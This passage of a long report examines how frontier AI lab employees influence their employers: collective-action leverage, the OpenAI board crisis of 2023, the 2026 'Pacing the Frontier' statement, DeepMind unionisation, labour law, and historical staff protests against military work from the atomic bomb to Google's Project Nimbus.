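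Employees who object to a release have more influence and face less risk when many of them act together. Suppose a release is worth $300 million to a lab, and each researcher who quits over it costs the lab $2 million in delay and recruitment. Ten resignations would cost $20 million, too little to change the lab's decision. The release would become unprofitable only if 151 researchers quit. The first people to object take the greatest risk and few want to be among them, so organisers often keep names secret until enough colleagues have signed.

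### What weakens it

Employees who hold equity share in the growth that restraint would slow. An employee with $3 million in unsold stock who forces a long delay may personally bear part of the cost. Steinhorn cites stock options and high pay as reasons unions are rare in the industry. In the United States, 3.7% of computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other occupations. Equity can also have the opposite effect once employees have sold it, because they can then afford to leave.

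Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had reduced the leverage staff had in 2018, when their revolt led Google to abandon Project Maven. Staff also have different priorities. A DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that American lab employees seemed to worry more about extinction than about military contracts, so a campaign about one issue may not attract people who care about the other.

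AI may eventually make many of these employees replaceable. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. That doesn't make 80% of its engineers dispensable, since people still decide what to build and check the results. For a while, automation could give more leverage to the few who understand the whole system. But a lab can more easily keep a few people happy with money than a few thousand, and its models would keep running during a strike. Organisers at DeepMind want a union before managers can say that researchers are replaceable too.

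### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The four directors who made the decision were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. As directors of the controlling nonprofit, they had a duty to its mission, not to investors. They gave staff almost no further explanation. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

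Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run its new AI research group.

On Monday, about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. Within a day, more than 700 had signed, over 90% of the staff. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

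The threat was believable because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who left, and its chief technology officer said it would match their pay. Employees who resign over safety rarely have such an offer. Many staff had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported that many had not wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. So the signatures don't show how many employees acted out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their shares, or to keep the company from collapsing.

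This was the most effective staff action at any frontier lab, and it defeated the board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. The staff were not opposing safety, though. Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, an outside law firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct did not require it. Toner said later that year that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the staff protected a chief executive from a board that was trying to supervise him, and most of them could not have known this.

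Boards and staff are both supposed to hold a lab to its promises, but at OpenAI the staff's threat left the board unable to use its main power.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

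One version of the statement lists 1,171 signatories. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. The count had risen above 1,300 by 4 August.

The signatories made their request to Washington and did not ask their employers to stop or slow down. Peter Wildeford, who spoke to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, but not a pause itself (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The people with the most inside knowledge of the labs, including some who run them, thus accepted that the competition problem was real. That is strong testimony against relying on each lab's own promises, although asking Washington was also easier for the signatories than confronting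 their managers would have been.

Employees risked little by signing the statement, partly because their managers agreed with it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have feared their employers, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention.

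In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. The staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, and some people who didn't sign may have agreed with the statement, but it had far less support inside OpenAI than the letter for Altman had.

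Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signatories were "softpedaling" a risk of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was soft but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added a comment that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The joint statement leaves out that demand, which the signatories could have put to their own employers.

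ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond. In his office's *STATEMENT* (2026), Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the signatories and called for mandatory rules. The White House took up other measures first, and none of the four points in its September accord with the labs concerns pacing.

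### Unions at Google

A union can repeat its demands every year, so its influence can last longer than a letter's. The Alphabet Workers Union began in the United States in January 2021 with just over 200 members, and it admits contractors as well as employees of Google's parent company. It has mostly worked without formal recognition, so Google has no general duty to bargain with it. In July 2026, its members rallied for job protections (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

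In April 2023, contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 for the union. Google refused to bargain, arguing that it was not their employer. The workers were easy to replace, and their unanimous vote did not stop the contracting firm, Cognizant, from laying them off early the next year.

DeepMind's researchers in London are much harder to replace. In May 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only union members took part, so the figure does not measure support among all staff. The members want Google to end its AI work for the US and Israeli militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU's plans included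 research strikes, in which staff would stop improving core products such as Gemini.

Google declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite. A spokesperson described the unions' approach as a request to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). This description left out everything the organisers had campaigned about. The company did agree to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. By 1 December, staff expected a ballot of about 1,200 people soon.

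The campaign may already have had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union, resigned over military contracts and published her employment agreement, which barred her from ever criticizing DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such agreements, and that employees think the bad publicity has made managers more cautious about opposing the union.

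Recent changes in British law help the organisers. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas previously at least 40% of the workforce in question had to vote yes. If 600 of DeepMind's 1,200 staff vote, 301 yes votes are now enough, while the old rule required 480. On 30 October 2026, unions also gained a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit. Three days later, another union, Prospect, announced an access agreement covering Google's British offices.

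Competition between unions could hinder recognition. *Statutory Recognition*, the government's guidance, says the tribunal in charge must reject rival applications for overlapping groups of staff if each union has at least 10% of its group as members. A union that loses a ballot must wait three years before applying again for the same group.

### What labour law protects

Labour law mostly protects employees who act together over their own jobs. The protection is much weaker when they object to what their employer makes or who uses it.

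| Question | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What must an employer discuss with a recognised union? | Pay, hours and other working conditions | Pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to more |
| Does the law protect a strike over a product's ethics? | Probably not, unless staff connect it to their working conditions | Only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about employment matters |
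| Which staff does it leave out? | Supervisors, managers who shape policy, and independent contractors | Managers have no general exclusion, but may fall outside the group the union represents |

The US National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. But in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. In 2004, the board that applies the act denied protection to two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Lab employees who protest that a model endangers the public are in a similar position. California law also limits employers' power to punish political activity, which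 would probably cover signing a petition to the federal government.

In 1980, the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers, and therefore excluded from the law's protection, because they effectively decided its academic policy. A senior researcher who chooses what a lab trains next could be excluded for the same reason, so the law may give the least protection to the employees with the most leverage.

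British organisers can try to turn an ethical demand into an employment one. In 1977, broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have been if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members decline such work. DeepMind's organisers are asking for a similar term, a right of moral refusal. That demand may not be enough, because a senior judge later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute merely by demanding a new contract term, and Parliament has since narrowed the legal definition. DeepMind's managers already argue that staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts.

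Staff at several labs could in theory bring about a joint pause that the companies may not legally agree among themselves. If they all refused to work on a dangerous model, every lab would be held back at once, so none would gain an advantage over the others. American antitrust law exempts unions acting in a labour dispute, but not companies agreeing to a joint pause. However, a court might not see a refusal to build a dangerous model as a labour dispute, and unions can lose the exemption by acting together with employers. A campaign with the chief executives' support, like Pacing the Frontier, would therefore be on weaker legal ground than one they opposed.

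### Whom employees speak for

Frontier lab employees are unelected and highly paid, live mostly in a few expensive cities, and often own shares in the company they are supposed to restrain. In May 2026, more than 60 people affiliated with Trump complained that "unelected elites" could gain undue control over AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They wanted the government to review powerful models before release. Their objection could reasonably apply to researchers as well as executives.

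In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan draw on a decade of protests to identify three grounds on which workers claim a say: the technology affects them, they want control over what their labour produces, and they know the systems closely. They also divide the handling of a harm into identifying it, deciding what to do and responding. Close knowledge of the systems gives employees a strong claim to be heard when a harm is being identified, but a much weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

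Employees' control over their own labour justifies refusing a task, because an employer or a government can look for someone else to do it. But if only 50 people can do the work and all of them refuse, they have in effect vetoed it. Staff are powerful because so few people can do their work, and the democratic objection to their using that power is serious for the same reason.

The objection is therefore stronger in some cases than in others. It barely applies to the signatories of Pacing the Frontier, who asked an elected government to act. At DeepMind, it is a stronger objection to the demand to end all work for the US military than to each employee's right to refuse. It is strongest against the letter supporting Altman, because OpenAI's employees were deciding who would supervise a company whose mission was to benefit all of humanity. The directors were also unelected, but they had a legal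 duty to that mission, and the staff did not.

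## Staff resistance to military and government work, 1945 to 2025

The demand by some DeepMind staff that Google end its military work has a long history. Scientists building the atomic bomb tried to influence its use in 1945. Since then, researchers and other workers have opposed missiles, South African identity papers, space weapons and cloud services for armies. A government was usually the customer, and sometimes also the employer, so staff could rarely expect it to pass the law they wanted.

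### The atomic bomb

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of all the United Nations watching.

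The Franck Report of June 1945 opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mostly because of the arms race that would follow. If countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. If they couldn't, America would still gain by keeping the bomb secret for longer, because its rivals would start building their own later and without knowing that the weapon worked.

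Seven scientists wrote the report, including Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project. In July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the laboratory signed it, including the director of its biology division, research assistants and a technician. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of its scientists, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by full use if Japan didn't surrender. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in America in front of Japanese observers, and 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would lead to the fewest Allied deaths.

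The government rejected the Franck Report within days. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of senior scientists concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. On 21 June, the committee advising on the bomb's use recommended dropping it as soon as possible, without warning. Szilard's petition did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the Espionage Act and found none. Gene Dannen published the petition with the signers' job titles, which he took from archived lists. The lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven.

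The scientists had more success after the war. In October 1945, Congress took up a bill that would have given the military a share in controlling atomic energy and threatened people who broke its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison. Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that researchers at the four main Manhattan Project sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. A rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian control.

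That control was still in place five years later, but the international agreement that Franck and Szilard most wanted was never reached. The Franck Report had predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left the Manhattan Project. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he asked to go home to Britain late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up trying to build one. He made no demands about the project. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds.

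Security officers responded with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He says in *Rotblat Account* that he easily disproved the story, but that the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues therefore never heard the argument that might have persuaded some of them to follow him. Those who shared his doubts told him they were staying because they were curious whether the bomb would work, believed it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the others had no moral scruples about the work.

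Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did military research during the Second World War. Afterwards, a researcher at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels* and said he did not expect to publish any future work that militarists could use to do damage. He asked other scientists only to make up their own minds if they received similar requests.

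Wiener acted alone and was not an employee of the company. Strand reports in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that he also made national news by cancelling a talk at an MIT symposium because the military had paid for it. The company had little need to respond, because the paper belonged to a government body that could supply it. Wiener admitted this in his letter, writing that he could "only protest *pro forma*". He valued the refusal because it let him raise the moral question in public. The United States still built guided missiles, and it had intercontinental ones in service by 1959.

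### Polaroid and the South African passbooks

In 1970, Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in passbooks. Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, which the government used to control where they lived and worked. Polaroid equipment produced 20% of that year's passbook pictures, according to company figures quoted by The Harvard Crimson. Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. According to Jones, a scholar of Black photography, they wanted Polaroid to stop selling to the South African government, publicly condemn apartheid and give its South African profits to African liberation movements.

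The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970) reported that more than 200 people, most of them Polaroid employees, attended a rally that October. Polaroid had over 10,000 workers in the United States and no union.

Polaroid first denied selling its identification equipment for use in apartheid. Two weeks after the rally, it announced that it would halt sales that might help the apartheid programme, even indirectly. It then sent a delegation to South Africa and, in January 1971, used full-page newspaper advertisements to announce what it called an experiment. The company would stay in the country without selling to the government, while its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, improved pay and training for Black workers.

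Hunter and Williams called for a worldwide boycott and took their case to the United Nations. Polaroid then warned employees that they could lose their jobs for publicly supporting a boycott. According to Rubenzahl's *Polaroid Fires Workers* (1971), an activist's account from the time, the company suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, who worked in sales, on 10 February and fired them two weeks later. Williams had left in October. He said the company had forced him out, but Polaroid said he had resigned.

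Polaroid's restriction was nominally in force for almost seven years. In November 1977, a *Boston Globe* reporter revealed that Polaroid's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had been selling film for passbooks to the South African government, in breach of Polaroid's policy. Polaroid dropped the distributor and stopped all direct sales to South Africa. GBH's *Say Brother; Polaroid in South Africa* calls Polaroid the first major American firm to withdraw from the country for political reasons.

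*The World Is Watching* (2006) argues that the campaign also led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired students to demand that universities sell their shares in such companies. In 1986, Congress passed sanctions over President Reagan's veto, including a ban on exporting computers to the agencies that enforced apartheid. The two Polaroid employees can take only a small part of the credit for the sanctions, but the law applied a restriction much like the one they had wanted to every American exporter, and a company could not quietly drop it.

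### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983, Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, funded research on weapons that could shoot down missiles in flight. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge against it. According to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, signers promised not to seek or accept SDI money and said they hoped to turn the public and Congress against the programme.

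By May 1986, 3,700 university faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse SDI funding, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* later put the total at nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates and almost 60% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. Most were academics who could look for money elsewhere. Scientists at industrial and national laboratories usually couldn't choose who funded their work, and for some of them signing the pledge would have amounted to promising to resign, so they signed a milder letter asking Congress to limit the programme.

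According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office said the pledge would have no impact because most signers worked in irrelevant fields. The office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them, so it could have lost 2,700 and still spent its budget, though perhaps on worse research. A senior Pentagon official had also told senators that he was not keen to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims.

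Most physicists shared the signers' poor opinion of SDI but not their view that scientists should refuse to study it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%.

Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for. In 1991, his successor reduced its aim to stopping a limited attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the SDI office with one that concentrated on shorter-range missiles. The pledge may have helped sceptics in Congress, but the cost, the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War would probably have been enough to shrink the programme without it.

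David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long consulted for the military, sat on a panel advising the SDI office on the computers that would run a battle. Its ten members earned $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. He resigned in protest in June 1985 and submitted eight essays explaining why nobody could build software that the country could trust with its defence.

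*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. An engineer can test a beam under a few loads and infer how it will behave under those in between, because a small change in load causes only a small change in the result. In software, a tiny change in the input can cause a completely different result, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make software reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and fixing the faults that appear in use.

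Nobody could test SDI's software by staging a full nuclear attack, and a real attack would end before programmers could repair anything. The software would also have to distinguish warheads from decoys, using a network that the enemy might already have damaged. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work, even if it did.

The rest of the panel disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed within several years. But it also called managing the battle "the paramount strategic defense problem" and rejected designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards. It preferred loosely connected parts because engineers could then judge the whole system by testing small pieces of it.

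Much of the disagreement was about the goal. Parnas judged SDI by Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete, while the panel thought an early system only had to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. No one built the shield Reagan had described, so nobody tested Parnas's prediction directly. His resignation removed one adviser from the programme, but critics could use his argument without having to trust him, and supporters had to answer it on technical grounds.

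### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon was collecting drone footage faster than analysts could watch it, so in 2017 it started Project Maven to apply AI to the footage. Google supplied software to detect objects such as vehicles in the video. After Google's role became public in March 2018, employees wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

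About 4,000 of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company signed, and about a dozen resigned. Separately, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to qualify for sensitive military work, and the company postponed the feature.

On 1 June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed four applications that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google would continue to work with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October, it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth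 up to $10 billion, citing the new principles and its lack of some required security certifications.

Google's weapons pledge covered less than its staff had asked for. It applied only to technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help someone to do so. A lawyer could argue that software for labelling objects in a video fell outside that definition, even if an officer later used the labels to choose a target. General cloud services fell even further outside it, and in December 2022 Google and three other companies won shares of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total.

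Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that welcomes military work, took over much of it, and other contractors did the rest. In February 2024, an American defence official said Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. By May 2025, Palantir's contract for the system had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. Google's managers had told staff that its original contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested they had expected much more to follow.

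On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't exclude weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued in the announcement that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with them to support national security. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use its technology. Five months after the removal, the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million.

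### Microsoft's headset for soldiers

In November 2018, Microsoft won a $480 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which displays digital images over the wearer's view, for the US Army. The army wanted the headset to help soldiers detect and engage enemies more quickly. The following February, employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and set up an independent ethics board. They said they had joined to build headsets for architects and surgeons, and that no one had asked them whether soldiers should use the headsets to kill.

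A few hundred of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees signed. Within days, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Microsoft had already said that employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another one, which addressed individual objections but did not change the headset project.

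In 2021, the army agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion worth of headsets over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut the money for them. In February 2025, six years after the letter, Microsoft announced that Anduril, a weapons maker, would take over the programme and that Microsoft would provide cloud computing. Nothing suggests that Microsoft gave up making the headset because its staff had objected.

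### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. Employees at both companies asked them to withdraw, saying that the services would support the surveillance of Palestinians. Google's AI Principles were in force when it signed the contract.

About 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees anonymously signed the first public letter in October 2021. The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began two years later. On 16 April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of its cloud chief, and police arrested nine of them.

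The next day, Google fired 28 people. It later dismissed more, and the organisers counted about 50 in total, including some who they said had only watched. Pichai wrote to staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google said that Nimbus was not for highly sensitive or classified military work, while the protesters pointed to reports that the defence ministry had its own entry point into the system. Some of those dismissed complained to the federal labour board that Google had retaliated against them for protected activity.

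Five years after the first letter, Google was still working for the Israeli government. In 2018 the company had given in to a staff petition with about 4,000 signatures, but it now had a larger contract, a more cautious workforce after mass layoffs, and a foreign government as its customer. The protesters had also moved from petitions to occupying offices, which made it easier for managers to justify firing them. The effects of these differences cannot be separated in a single case.

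### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) Many more staff signed its petition than joined its protests. In April 2025, two engineers interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event, and in August protesters entered the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the activists, including four within days of the office protest.

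In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. He cited Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

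Microsoft met only a fraction of the staff's demands, since its other work for the Israeli military continued. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon. It is too early to know whether the restriction will last.

Smith credited the newspaper's reporting, not the protests. But the protests had kept attention on the issue inside Microsoft for more than a year, and managers might have responded less to a news story if their staff had been indifferent. The case also shows a weakness in use restrictions. Microsoft promises not to look at its customers' data, so it investigated by studying its own business records. A company that keeps this promise may have to learn from journalists how customers are using its services.

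### What nearly seven years of restraint achieved

Google kept its pledge on weapons and surveillance for six years and eight months, and whether that counts as success depends on what the pledge was meant to achieve.

The staff letter of 2018 was mainly about what Google should do. For employees who didn't want to build weapons, having their employer mostly agree with them for nearly seven years was a real gain, even though the policy later changed. If the staff also wanted to keep the Pentagon from using AI to analyse drone footage, they failed almost at once, because the military found other suppliers and lost some time at most.

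The restraint could also have given legislators time to write rules for military AI, but they made little use of it. Congress passed no law limiting what AI companies could sell to the armed forces. In 2023 the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. That directive binds the military, not its suppliers, and a later administration can rewrite it.

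Keeping the pledge also became more expensive. In 2018, Google gave up a small contract that might have led to larger ones. By 2025, AI was central to military planning and Google's rivals were competing for military contracts. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google's decision to drop the pledge therefore fits the prediction that companies abandon a promise once it costs them enough, although its leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

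Congress was paying for Maven, so the lack of a law against AI in targeting reflected what elected politicians wanted. Such a law could have preserved the staff's victory, because it would have covered Palantir as well as Google and neither company could have repealed it. But where staff oppose their own government's policy, a law is more likely to require the work than to forbid it. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised that possibility.

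The Maven campaign is therefore good evidence that employees can make a company accept a restriction, but not that they can make it last. It is also weaker evidence about safety rules than about weapons. A legislature that wants powerful weapons may still want a lab to test its models properly, in which case the law and staff pressure would both promote testing.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | Immediate response | Five or more years later |
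|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | One physicist | Permission to leave, but not to say why | The bomb existed, and he was campaigning against nuclear weapons |
| Franck and Szilard, 1945 | Seven authors, 70 petitioners | Bombing without warning | Civilian control by law, but no international control |
| Wiener, 1947 | One professor | None needed | Missile work had continued |
| Polaroid, 1970 | Two founders, a rally of over 200 | Ban on government sales, then dismissals | Withdrawal in 1977, after a reporter exposed a breach |
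| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | About 6,500 academics | Officials turned to other applicants | A reduced programme, mostly for other reasons |
| Parnas, 1985 | One adviser | Panel disagreed, but ranked battle management as the main problem | No complete shield |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers, a dozen resignations | Contract not renewed, pledge published | Other contractors did the work, and Google dropped the pledge |
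| HoloLens, 2019 | A few hundred signers | Refusal | Another company took over after technical problems |
| Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | About 90 signers at Google, then sit-ins | About 50 dismissals at Google | Work continued |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | A small group of protesters, more petitioners | Dismissals, then some services withdrawn | Too recent |

The number of people who took part explains little about how much effect a protest had. The SDI pledge had the most signers and probably the least direct effect, because the Pentagon had ten proposals for every one it could fund. Google's staff had more influence with fewer signatures because the company could not as easily find equally good replacements for researchers who left.

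Employers gave way most readily when little revenue was at stake. Polaroid stopped selling to one foreign government, Google let a $9 million contract lapse, and Microsoft withdrew some services from a single unit. Managers refused when the contract was large, as with HoloLens and Nimbus. This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping that staff will make a lab hold back its most profitable model, though Google's withdrawal from the $10 billion cloud competition is a partial exception.

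When one company refused the work, another supplier could usually do it. That was true of Maven and, reportedly, of storing the data that Unit 8200 had kept with Microsoft. Wiener knew that the aircraft company could get his paper elsewhere. Competition makes a lab reluctant to hold back alone, and it also limits what staff can achieve by making their lab hold back.

Outsiders mattered most for enforcing the restrictions that companies did accept. Polaroid's distributor broke the company's ban, and Unit 8200 used Azure when Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance. In both cases, journalists discovered the breach and the company then acted quickly. Staff had drawn attention to the issue but lacked the evidence, because the misuse took place at a distributor or inside a customer's account.

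The most durable results came through law. Atomic scientists failed to influence the bombing of Japan but helped write the rules for atomic energy, and the boycott that began at Polaroid became part of a movement that won sanctions. Both groups had to persuade people far beyond their workplaces, so their success had a democratic backing that a threat to quit lacks.

These patterns come from a small and biased sample. People remember these ten cases because they involved famous scientists, large companies or a public fight, so the cases cannot show how often staff resistance succeeds. A petition that a manager ignores and no journalist hears about leaves no record. Neither does a contract that a company quietly declines because it expects its engineers to object, and staff may have had their greatest influence in such cases.

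## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike Google, which eventually dropped the military restriction its staff had won, Anthropic refused to drop two of its own. In February 2026, the US government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every defence contractor. Two federal courts have since disagreed on whether that was legal.

### Two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

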